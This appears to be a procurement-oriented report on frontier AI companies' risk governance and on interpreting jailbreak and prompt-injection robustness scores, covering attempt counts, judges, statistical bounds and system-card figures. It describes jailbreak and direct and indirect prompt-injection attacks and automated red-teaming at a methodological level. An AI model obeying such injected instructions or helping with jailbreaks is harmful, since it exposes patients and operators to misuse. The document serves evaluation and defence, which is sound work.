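SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, looked for risk governance roles in the safety frameworks of 12 companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), risk governance covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The risk ownership criterion is whether a framework assigns responsibility for risks to identifiable people.

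Microsoft scored highest on that criterion, at 75%, because it delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives. NVIDIA and Anthropic scored 50%, and the other nine companies scored 25% or less. Anthropic lost marks because its policy doesn't make clear whether the Responsible Scaling Officer owns the company's AI risks or advises the people who do. An officer who approves releases looks more like an owner, and in that case Anthropic still needs someone to challenge the officer.

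For risk governance as a whole, Anthropic scored 49%, G42 (a company in Abu Dhabi) 38% and OpenAI 35%. Microsoft scored 25%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%, and the median was 20%. The health service shouldn't rely on the total, because Microsoft had the best score for naming risk owners but only about half of Anthropic's overall score. Internal audit was weak at almost every company, and seven of the 12 scored zero, including OpenAI and Meta.

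OpenAI scored 90% each for its Safety Advisory Group and board oversight, but zero for an executive risk officer. Its July 2026 reorganisation may have brought it closer to real risk ownership, since separate leaders now cover separate risks. The health service would need to ask whether each leader can change safeguards and delay a product, or only write assessments.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether companies had made commitments, not whether they kept them, and they warn that a company with a thin framework may have stronger internal governance than the document suggests. Their marks for Anthropic also appear to predate version 3 of its policy. Written commitments still have some legal force, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation.

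### Protection for staff who report a risk owner

A risk owner who hides a problem is usually senior, and those most likely to notice are junior colleagues. Whistleblower protection gives them a way to report the problem to someone above the owner. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic and G42 at 90% on this criterion, Microsoft and xAI at 75%, and OpenAI at 25%. Anthropic promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, contracts that forbid criticism of the company, in ways that could stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI has a whistleblower policy, but its framework doesn't commit to protecting whistleblowers from retaliation.

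A company with a good whistleblowing policy may still discourage criticism in practice. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy to be of reasonable quality but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. OpenAI required departing employees to accept non-disparagement terms or risk losing shares they had already earned, until it dropped the practice in May 2024 after public criticism. A buyer will therefore learn more from a bidder's standard exit contract than from its statement of values. The buyer can also ask how many safety complaints reached the board in the past year and what the board did about them.

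### Unfair comparisons of ownership

Giving a company points for its legal form rewards a promise rather than a result. Warby Parker, which sells glasses, is also a public benefit corporation. The form sets out what directors must consider, but someone still has to find out what they decided. Founder control needs the same caution. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. So it would be odd to count this arrangement as a safety measure at Anthropic and a danger at Meta without looking at how the founders used it.

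Comparing a subsidiary with a stand-alone company can understate or overstate the subsidiary's controls. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and says it complements Google's existing practices. Someone who reads only the framework may miss controls that Alphabet runs for the whole group, but crediting all of Alphabet's controls may mean counting auditors who have never examined an AI model. The fair method is to follow one decision at both companies, such as the release of a particular model, from the team that built it to the highest person who could stop it.

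A fair comparison also covers how much power a parent company has over its subsidiary. After Google bought DeepMind, DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, and Google ended those talks in 2021. Final authority over xAI moved to SpaceX's board in February 2026, so older descriptions of xAI's own directors no longer show who has the final say.

DeepSeek has published neither a full safety framework nor a governance structure, so the entry for its risk owner should be "unknown", not "none". But if the health service asks a bidder who owns the risk, gives it time and a confidential way to reply, and still gets no answer, it can refuse to rely on that company for lack of assurance.

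### Anthropic and Google DeepMind on five questions

In this comparison, "documented" means that a legal filing or published rule establishes the answer. "Claimed" means that the company has made a promise about its conduct that outsiders haven't confirmed.

| Question | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects most of the directors at the top? | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (documented) | Alphabet's stockholders (documented) |
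| Must those directors balance profit against a public purpose? | Yes, and stockholders can sue over it (documented) | No, Alphabet is an ordinary corporation (documented) |
| Have the directors ever overruled management on safety? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who owns the risk that someone uses a model to build a weapon? | The Responsible Scaling Officer has the nearest role (documented); whether the officer owns the risk is unknown | Unknown |
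| Can staff report that person without retaliation? | Yes, with a route to the board (claimed) | Yes, under Alphabet's general code of conduct (claimed); any separate route for AI safety is unknown |

Anthropic has the stronger documented position on the first two questions if the buyer wants directors who can put safety ahead of profit. Neither company has publicly answered the third, though the answers would be the best evidence of whether that legal difference matters in practice. On the fourth, Anthropic can at least point to a role, while Google DeepMind would have to name someone and show what that person is allowed to stop. The health service should put the third and fourth questions to both bidders before scoring either on ownership.

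## What a robustness score measures

Supplier A told the health service that its model refused almost every harmful request in testing. Buyers usually see robustness reported as a number like this, which is easy to misread. Two testers could correctly report attack success rates of 1% and 60% for the same model in the same week.

### From a request to a percentage

A tester starts with a set of harmful requests, such as 100 questions about overdoses that a patient in distress might ask. The tester then chooses an attack, which is a way of presenting each request to make the model more likely to comply. Sending the requests unchanged gives a baseline. The tester also fixes the system's settings, which include the developer's standing instructions, any filters, and the temperature, a number that controls how much the answers vary when someone repeats a question. The system then produces one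 response per request, or perhaps hundreds. A judge, which may be a person, a list of rules or another AI model, marks each response as a success or a failure for the attacker. Finally, the tester combines the marks into a single figure, a step researchers call aggregation.

The same responses can produce attack success rates that differ severalfold, depending on how the tester counts them. Suppose the tester collects ten responses to each of the 100 requests, and the judge marks 30 of the 1,000 responses as successes, spread over 12 requests. The attack success rate is 3% if the tester counts responses, but 12% if the tester counts requests with at least one success. If a request counts only when all ten attempts succeed, the rate could be 0%.

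*The Great Pretender* (2026) explains that the lenient and strict counts suit different purposes. The lenient count covers requests that broke at least once, which matters to an attacker who needs to succeed only once. The strict count measures how reliable an attack is. The two can differ widely even for a strong attack. An attack that works 90% of the time on a request will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but has only a 35% chance of succeeding all ten times.

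### What makes two scores comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) use a medical trial to explain the problem. They all work at Microsoft, which has its own AI products, but readers can check their argument against the published studies they discuss.

In their example, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. To call the new treatment better, the researchers must also infer that other patients would fare similarly, and decide how much survival matters relative to side effects or cost. Now suppose they had measured survival after two years for the new treatment and after three years for the standard one. Recruiting more patients wouldn't make the two rates comparable, because they would still cover different periods. No reasonable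 medical researcher would make this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues find its equivalent in well-cited studies of jailbreaks.

A written threat model for a robustness test has three parts. The success criteria define exactly which responses count as harmful. The goal distribution describes which harmful things attackers want and how often they want each one. The conditions cover what attackers know, what they can use and how many attempts they get. Together these define a true rate, the probability that such an attacker achieves such a goal. Testers never observe this rate, so they estimate it using a sample of requests in place of the full distribution and a fallible judge in place of the criteria.

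A sound comparison of two scores needs both conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the true rates behind the scores are worth comparing, as three-year survival rates are. Measurement validity means that each score accurately estimates its own true rate. A test can have one without the other. For example, if a tester defined a harmful response as one containing the word "hibiscus", the measurement could be perfectly accurate but have nothing to do with safety.

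Badly chosen requests are one cause of invalid scores. Chu and colleagues tested models on 160 requests that were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. For political activities, they reported a success rate above 80% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues later compared the ten political requests with OpenAI's policy of the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in one case, was borderline in seven, and was clearly allowed in two. Many of the requests only asked whether the model was able to do something. A model could therefore have answered nearly all ten and looked very unsafe without doing much wrong.

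The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of harm. If a model fails on 30% of requests about crime and 10% of those about hate speech, the crime requests may simply have been easier to get answered. Testers have no standard way to make requests equally difficult across subjects.

Running the same procedure on every model helps but doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer has trained its model on the test's requests, that model's score no longer measures the same thing as the other models' scores. Identical procedures aren't always necessary either. A health service that works in English and French would need different requests in each language, but could still compare the results if it defined a harmful answer the same way in both.

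Testers who only want to find and fix weaknesses can ignore most of this, because even one break they can reproduce is useful without a percentage.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

Suppose an attack has a probability p of succeeding each time someone tries it on a given request. The probability that it fails K times in a row is (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

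With p at 1%, the attack has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, and a 98% chance in 400. The model is equally robust throughout, but a tester who tries each request once will report a 1% success rate, while one who tries each request 90 times will report 60%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Attackers who learn from each refusal violate the first assumption. Requests also differ in difficulty, so one score can't be converted into the other. Suppose two models each have an average success rate of 1% per attempt over 100 requests. Model X has a 1% chance of complying on each attempt at any request, while Model Y always complies with one request and never with the other 99. After 90 attempts at each request, an attacker will have succeeded on about 60 requests with Model X but only one with Model Y. Predicting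 the 90-attempt score therefore requires the results for each request.

Researchers have compared scores based on very different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their method succeeded on 89% of requests and an established rival on 31%. For each request, they picked the most promising of 392 responses for their own method but collected only one for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 attempts.

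Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of Chu's 160 requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, 50 times at a high temperature. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 specialised methods in Chu's study had scored 88% on that model. The judges weren't identical, so the five-point gap means little, but repeated attempts may explain a good part of the success credited to an attack's ingenuity.

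The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attack methods on 50 harmful requests against three small models with downloadable weights: Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. On Vicuna, one method succeeded on 64% of requests and another on 32%, but the first was allowed up to 25 responses per request, spread over five searches, and the second only one response. When the researchers limited both methods to five responses per request and the first to a single search, the first method's success rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. Because a single search also has fewer starting points, the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the number of responses.

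These models are much weaker than anything the health service's bidders would offer, and Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't repeat the full experiment or test for statistical significance. So large a reversal on 50 requests is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the percentages don't show how current products would rank.

Their simplest experiment used no attack. When they sent Llama 2 the 50 requests once each, an AI judge found no harmful answers. When they sent each request 100 times, at the default temperature of a common program for running language models, the same judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. One of the researchers read the responses and put the figure at about 42%, though without formal criteria. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

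*The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared judging Llama 3.1 8B, another small Meta model, on one response per request with judging it on 20. The verdict from one response differed from the majority verdict of the 20 on about 7.5% of requests, and testers needed at least three responses per request to reach 95% agreement with the majority.

Most attacks also have adjustable settings, and a tester may publish the result for only one version. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) compared the best single version of an attack with all the versions they tried. Across two families of attack and three models, the share of requests broken by at least one version was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share broken by the best single version.

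### Who decides whether an attack worked

Nguyen and colleagues used three judges. A keyword rule counted a response as a successful attack if it contained no standard refusal phrase. A trained classifier gave each response a risk score. Qwen3-30B, a larger AI model, assessed each response against written criteria covering whether it refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was. One attack method scored 96.0% with the keyword rule, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with the AI judge. It ranked first of the eight methods with two judges and last with the third.

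Part of the gap came from responses that neither refused nor helped. The researchers read 50 Vicuna responses and found that 31 only restated the request. But the AI judge wasn't always the strictest, since another method scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the AI judge. Nobody had checked the AI judge against human labels, and it had helped to run two of the attacks, so its figures aren't a reliable standard for the other two judges. Changing the judge in this study reordered the attacks, but Vicuna was the most vulnerable model with all three.

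In other tests, the choice of judge has reversed which model looked more robust. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who ran one attack on two Anthropic models. With a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Haiku looked more robust. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Sonnet did.

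A judge can create a difference between two equally robust models if it makes more mistakes on one than on the other. Here is an example with invented figures. Models X and Y both have a true attack success rate of 5%. The judge misses 10% of real successes on both. It also raises false alarms on 2% of X's safe answers and on 12% of Y's, perhaps because Y tends to discuss the subject at length before declining. The reported rate is the real successes that the judge catches plus its false alarms:

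- Model X: (90% × 5%) + (2% × 95%) = 4.5% + 1.9% = 6.4%
- Model Y: (90% × 5%) + (12% × 95%) = 4.5% + 11.4% = 15.9%

Model Y looks about two and a half times as vulnerable as Model X, although the models are equally robust. This can happen with real models. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as a harmful answer, but rarely made that error with other models.

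Even if a supplier's judge is equally accurate on every model, it can skew a comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is right 80% of the time on each of two models, both with a true success rate of 50%. Because the judge mostly misses successes on one model and mostly raises false alarms on the other, the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. The method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) subtracts the false alarm rate from the reported rate, then divides the result by the difference between the share of successes the judge catches and the false alarm rate. For Model Y this gives (15.9% − 12%) ÷ (90% − 12%), which is 5%. The same method corrects Model X's 6.4% to 5%.

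People have to label a sample of responses by hand to find the judge's error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If a judge catches 55% of successes and wrongly flags 45% of safe answers, the tester has to divide by the difference, 10%, so a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. A tester can reuse error rates from one model on another only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both. It doesn't for Models X and Y, so the tester would need labelled responses from each.

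Weak judges may be common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of test. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. One judge correctly classified 45% of one model's responses to plain requests and 58% of another's. In one comparison, correcting for false alarms moved an attack from most effective to least effective.

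The coin-flip result probably makes judges look worse than they are on a full set of responses. People labelled only the responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge should get right. But an attack success rate counts the flagged responses, so mistakes on them matter most.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would, after 50 independent attempts per request, count 39.5% of requests as broken even if the model never gave a harmful answer. A judge's false alarm rate on single responses is therefore lower than its rate in a test that counts a request as broken if any of 50 responses is flagged.

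### What a score of zero leaves open

Suppose Supplier A's tester made n independent attempts and none succeeded. If the true success rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n unless n is small. After 300 failed attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, and after 3,000, about 0.1%.

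*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. An AI test could easily report zero successes if its judge misses most of them.

Kaur (2026) applies the rule to AI in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A clean result on 520 requests, the size of a well-known public test set, is still consistent with a true rate of harmful answers as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the health service's assistant received 1,000 similar requests a month, it could give five or six harmful answers and still be consistent with the supplier's perfect score. If its patients asked quite different things, the test would set no limit on the rate.

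Related requests weaken a clean result further. Test sets often contain many variations on a few themes, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. By Kaur's formula, if the 520 requests came in groups of ten with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would be about as informative as 270 independent ones. An expert who spends a day adapting to a model's refusals has run one trial, however many messages they sent, because each message depended on the previous reply.

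One failed campaign by an expert can still be good evidence if the expert's method usually breaks weak models and usually fails on strong ones. Kaur gives the example of a method that breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were. If the method instead breaks acceptable models 85% of the time, a failure cuts the odds by only a third. Kaur therefore asks testers to try their method on a model they know to be weak and to publish how often it worked.

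Comparing two models takes far more data than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. If one model has a true rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 520 requests each, the chance is about 23%. If two bidders report rates of around 1% from a few hundred requests, the health service should treat them as tied.

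### Single messages and long conversations

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Both work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and may gain if buyers worry about weaknesses in AI models. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 separate prompts. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies over a conversation, and the 15 models faced a total of 6,986 attacks. The table shows the attack success rates for seven of the 15, with Grok's two settings counted as separate models.

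| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

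GPT-5.4 looked almost as robust as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but failed more than twice as often in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed on a third of the single prompts, yet it had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models in conversations. A buyer who saw only the single-prompt results would have ranked it far below GPT-5.4.

The last column reflects both persistence and a difference in what the tests counted, since one counted prompts and the other counted attacks within conversations. Comparing models within one column is safer than comparing figures across columns. The health service would probably give more weight to the multi-turn column, because a distressed patient may return to the same subject many times in one conversation.

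The two Grok rows describe the same model with reasoning, which lets it work through a problem before it answers, turned on or off. The multi-turn rate was 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. A supplier that turned reasoning off to get quicker replies could be selling a much less robust product than the one tested, under the same name. The health service should therefore specify the reasoning setting in the contract.

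Conley and Chang acknowledge several limits. Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with high success rates, so the figures don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. The models also ran without the filters that a finished product might add. Conley and Chang didn't recheck the existing success labels they used, so some of the differences between models could be due to the judge making more errors on some models than on others. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

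Small gaps in the results deserve little weight. Six models had multi-turn rates between 11.16% and 13.53%, but with roughly 465 attacks per model, chance alone could move each rate by about three points in either direction. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the attacks on each model came from only about 97 conversations, and attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent.

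### Facts to publish with a robustness score

Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often leave out how they calculated their success rates, and that a flawed comparison usually can't be fixed afterwards without detailed records. The health service should therefore ask each bidder for the results of every attempt on every request, or at least for the facts below. The list combines Chouldechova and colleagues' recommendations with those of Kaur and of Nguyen and colleagues, and includes the reasoning setting because of Cisco's result.

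1. The system and the date of the test, including the exact model version, standing instructions, filters, tools, temperature and reasoning setting.

2. The threat model, including what the attacker knows and can use.

3. The requests, with their number, their source and the rule for choosing them. The tester should also disclose how many are variations on one another and whether the developer could have trained on them.

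4. The versions of each attack that the tester tried, and whether the score covers one version or all of them. If the tester adapted an attack to one model, the others need the same effort.

5. The number of attempts per request, whether they were single messages or conversations, and the rule for stopping. Some attacks also use other AI models to prepare each attempt, so an equal number of responses may hide very unequal effort.

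6. The definition of success. A response that merely avoids refusing is a much weaker result for the attacker than one that gives useful help.

7. The judge, with its version, its instructions and its error rates against human labels for each model in the comparison. The tester should disclose whether the same judge also guided the attack.

8. What the percentage counts, with the raw numbers. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, so, as Kaur points out, readers can't work out the rate per response.

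9. A baseline, meaning the score for the same requests sent unchanged with the same number of attempts. If the score is zero, the tester should also report how the attack did against a model known to be weak.

10. The uncertainty, as a range around the score that allows for related requests, and the change in the score when the tester repeated the whole test. For a score of zero, this means the highest rate that the result still allows.

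## Reading the robustness figures that companies publish

Most bidders will answer the health service's questions about robustness by sending a system card. These can be very long. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 cards from nine developers, lists the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. The service needs the results on how well the product resists misuse by people who want harmful help from it, and how well it resists prompt injection, an attack that slips the model instructions it shouldn't follow. In a direct injection, the user types an instruction meant to override those of the developer or the business customer. In an indirect one, the attacker hides the instruction in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a referral letter that a patient uploads.

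### The newest cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Their joint system card covers safeguards against misuse separately from prompt injection, which it places under agent safety (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November and covers two models, Astra and Sol. In it, OpenAI discloses that jailbreak resistance got worse during development and that it responded by adjusting what both models refuse. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), credits the company for reporting this plainly but considers the problem only partly mitigated. Buyers therefore can't assume that OpenAI's newest model is its most robust.

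Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, covers the coverage of its misuse safeguards separately from their robustness to jailbreaks. It assesses both how severe jailbreaks are and how well the safeguards resist them, with separate results for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm. The report's headings for independent external testing come under the assessments of dangerous capabilities, so a buyer should check whether the external testers also tried to break the safeguards, which is a different task from finding out what the model can do. Google has since released a newer model, announced on 10 November in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). A bidder offering Carbon should show that the Argon results apply to it.

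The table gives headline results that Anthropic and OpenAI have published since June 2026. "Look up" marks a detail the buyer would have to find in the full card. The buyer would have to look up the number of attempts and the judge for every row.

| Model | Headline result | Who supplied the attacks | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark | Gray Swan, an AI security company | Look up |
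| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.05% of direct and 3.77% of indirect injections succeeded | OpenAI | Look up |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests | OpenAI | The model's trained refusals; look up the rest |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Look up | Cyber safeguards on |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | Resisted 97.13% of indirect injections | OpenAI | Look up |
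| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November) | Jailbreak resistance fell, and OpenAI adjusted the refusals | Look up | Look up |

The Anthropic results in the table can't be compared with the OpenAI results. Anthropic's claim about Opus 5.5 concerns the worst jailbreak anyone found, while OpenAI's figure for Astra is a share of requests. A model that refuses 91.5% of requests could still have a critical jailbreak among the other 8.5%, even if a model that refuses far fewer has none.

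The published figures are comparable only when they come from the same company. OpenAI reports a refusal rate of 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.5% for Astra on the same tests, and Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 with its predecessor, Opus 5. The Gray Swan benchmark is the best chance of a fair comparison between the two companies, because neither wrote it. Both would still have to run it under the same conditions, with their filters either both on or both off.

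### Several failure rates for one model

OpenAI has published at least four prompt injection results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The June version of the card listed scores of 1.000 for connectors, which link a model to services such as email, and 0.910 for function calls, in which the model sends a request to other software and reads the reply. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, pointed out this gap. OpenAI added the two results in the table on 3 August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). If the June scores are the share of tests passed, the same model failed 0%, 0.05%, 3.77% or 9% of the time, depending on the test.

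All four figures could be accurate, and OpenAI could advertise the first while a rival quoted the last. The health service should look for the test closest to its own product. If the assistant will fetch appointments or test results through function calls, the 0.910 is more relevant than the perfect score. As TechRepublic points out, the figures count successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, so none of them is the chance of a breach in real use. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. At 3.77% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would give about a 54% chance of at least one success.

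Companies also define failure by their own rules. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used a measure called "not_unsafe", in which an AI grader checks whether an answer is unsafe under OpenAI's policy. If one company's policy allows a model to discuss the maximum dose of a painkiller and another's forbids it, the same answer would pass at the first company and fail at the second. The stricter company's model would then appear less robust.

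A developer can also easily raise a model's refusal rate by making it refuse more requests of every kind. A model that declined every question would score 100% but be useless to patients. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. The service should ask every bidder for its refusal rates on both unsafe and harmless requests, measured on the same version of the product.

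Relative figures are even harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards "block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models. That could mean the share of harmful attempts blocked rose from 9% to 90%, or only from 1% to 10%. The figure also counts "potentially harmful" activity, so some of the extra activity blocked was probably harmless. OpenAI acknowledged the friction for ordinary users and let them retry on a less capable model.

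A company and an outsider sometimes disagree about whether an attack worked. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after Anthropic launched it, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. If a company counts only severe breaks, it can truthfully report none even when an outsider with a lower threshold reports several.

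### Private tests and familiar attackers

Developers have good reasons to keep test sets private. A published collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers, and a model might learn a public test's answers in training. But outsiders then can't tell how hard the tests were, or whether OpenAI's 91.5% and a rival's 95% came from requests of similar difficulty.

Public tests have also become less useful to the developers themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models scored so near the top of the commonly used robustness tests that the tests no longer separated one model from another. So OpenAI built GPT-Red, an AI model that attacks other models automatically, and trained it through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing against each other. The company uses GPT-Red to find weaknesses and fix them before wide release, and to produce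 the prompt injection scores it publishes.

OpenAI has therefore trained its models against GPT-Red, the same attacker it uses to test them. A low failure rate is good evidence that this training worked against GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that the models would resist a human attacker with different habits. Giving GPT-Red to every company wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a rival's model that hadn't been trained against it might do worse than OpenAI's even if the two were equally robust to every other attacker.

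Ordinary repairs have a similar effect. OpenAI improved GPT-5.6's defences against universal jailbreaks that its automated testing had found, which makes the product safer. But if a developer's next test contains many of the jailbreaks it has already blocked, the score will rise faster than the model's resistance to new ones.

A company can also trim a test based on how its own models performed, which makes its score harder to compare with a rival's. StrongREJECT is a public set of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks. For its GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI removed the examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. Suppose a set has 300 requests and every OpenAI model passes the same 200. A new model that fails 10 of the remaining 100 scores 90% on the trimmed set but would have scored 96.7% on the full one. OpenAI would look worse than it is next to a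 rival that used all 300. A rival tested on the trimmed set would face only requests that at least one OpenAI model had got wrong, and the requests that the rival's own model tends to fail might have been removed.

### The model tested and the product on sale

Many of the results in a card describe a configuration that no customer will use. Anthropic tested how Claude Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in that comparison, though it also helped most often with harmless and dual-use security work. These results are useful to engineers studying the model on its own, but they don't show a buyer how often the finished product would help an attacker.

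The difference can also favour the company. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Its handling of harmful requests improved on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, where the standing instructions include safety guidance. The health service would write the standing instructions for its own assistant, so it wouldn't get that improvement automatically. The result for the model alone may therefore be the better guide to what it is buying.

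Products also change after the card comes out. In August, two months after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards, which had been sending too many harmless questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer of these switches in the company's testing and lists lab results and symptoms among the subjects that would benefit. The change is good for a health service, but robustness results from before August apply to a stricter product. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks and said the margin was temporary while the company works to reduce false alarms. A buyer who signs a three-year contract because of that margin should ask what happens when it ends.

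Specialised versions of a model also need their own results. An expert quoted by Fortune warned that a version tailored for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model. The same could be true of a version that a supplier has tailored for medicine.

### Changes from one card to the next

Developers have to revise their tests as models improve, because a test that every model passes can't guide their work. OpenAI introduced a harder set of requests alongside its standard set and expected lower scores on the harder one. A reader who compared scores from the two sets would see an apparent decline in robustness that might not be real.

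Grading errors can also change the apparent trend between models. GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on the trimmed StrongREJECT set. OpenAI found that some of the apparent failures were grading errors, while the rest seemed to reflect a real decline on requests about illicit activities. A reader could not have separated these causes from the two scores alone.

A company may change a system card after publishing it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and amended it six days later to add a warning that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". It added the GPT-Red results to GPT-5.6's card more than five weeks after that card first appeared. Anyone comparing cards should therefore state the date they read each one and save a copy.

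### What companies leave out

In 2024 the main problem was that developers ran few tests in common. For *HELM Safety*, a Stanford project, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues checked whether developers or benchmark creators had reported results for 24 well-known models on five public safety benchmarks. By a count of their table, 17 of the 120 possible results were up to date, nine covered only an earlier version of the model, and 94 were missing. Thirteen models had no result on any of the five benchmarks.

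One of the benchmarks, HarmBench, measures how well jailbreaks work. Only three models had up-to-date results on it, and all three were OpenAI's, so a buyer that year couldn't have used it to compare current models from different companies. Results were scarce even though many tests existed. A review by Röttger and colleagues, cited by Kaiyom and colleagues, counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, and developers of leading models had used 12 of them.

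Some companies then published late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, although it had promised governments that it would disclose such information. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that a card was coming, but it still hadn't appeared a week later. When it did, an AI governance expert called it meagre. Fortune reported that OpenAI also declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 that spring, saying it was not a frontier model.

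Stanford HAI found the same pattern across the industry in its 2026 AI Index. Almost all leading developers reported results on capability benchmarks, but few reported results on benchmarks for safety, fairness and related subjects. The AI Index also cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much companies disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

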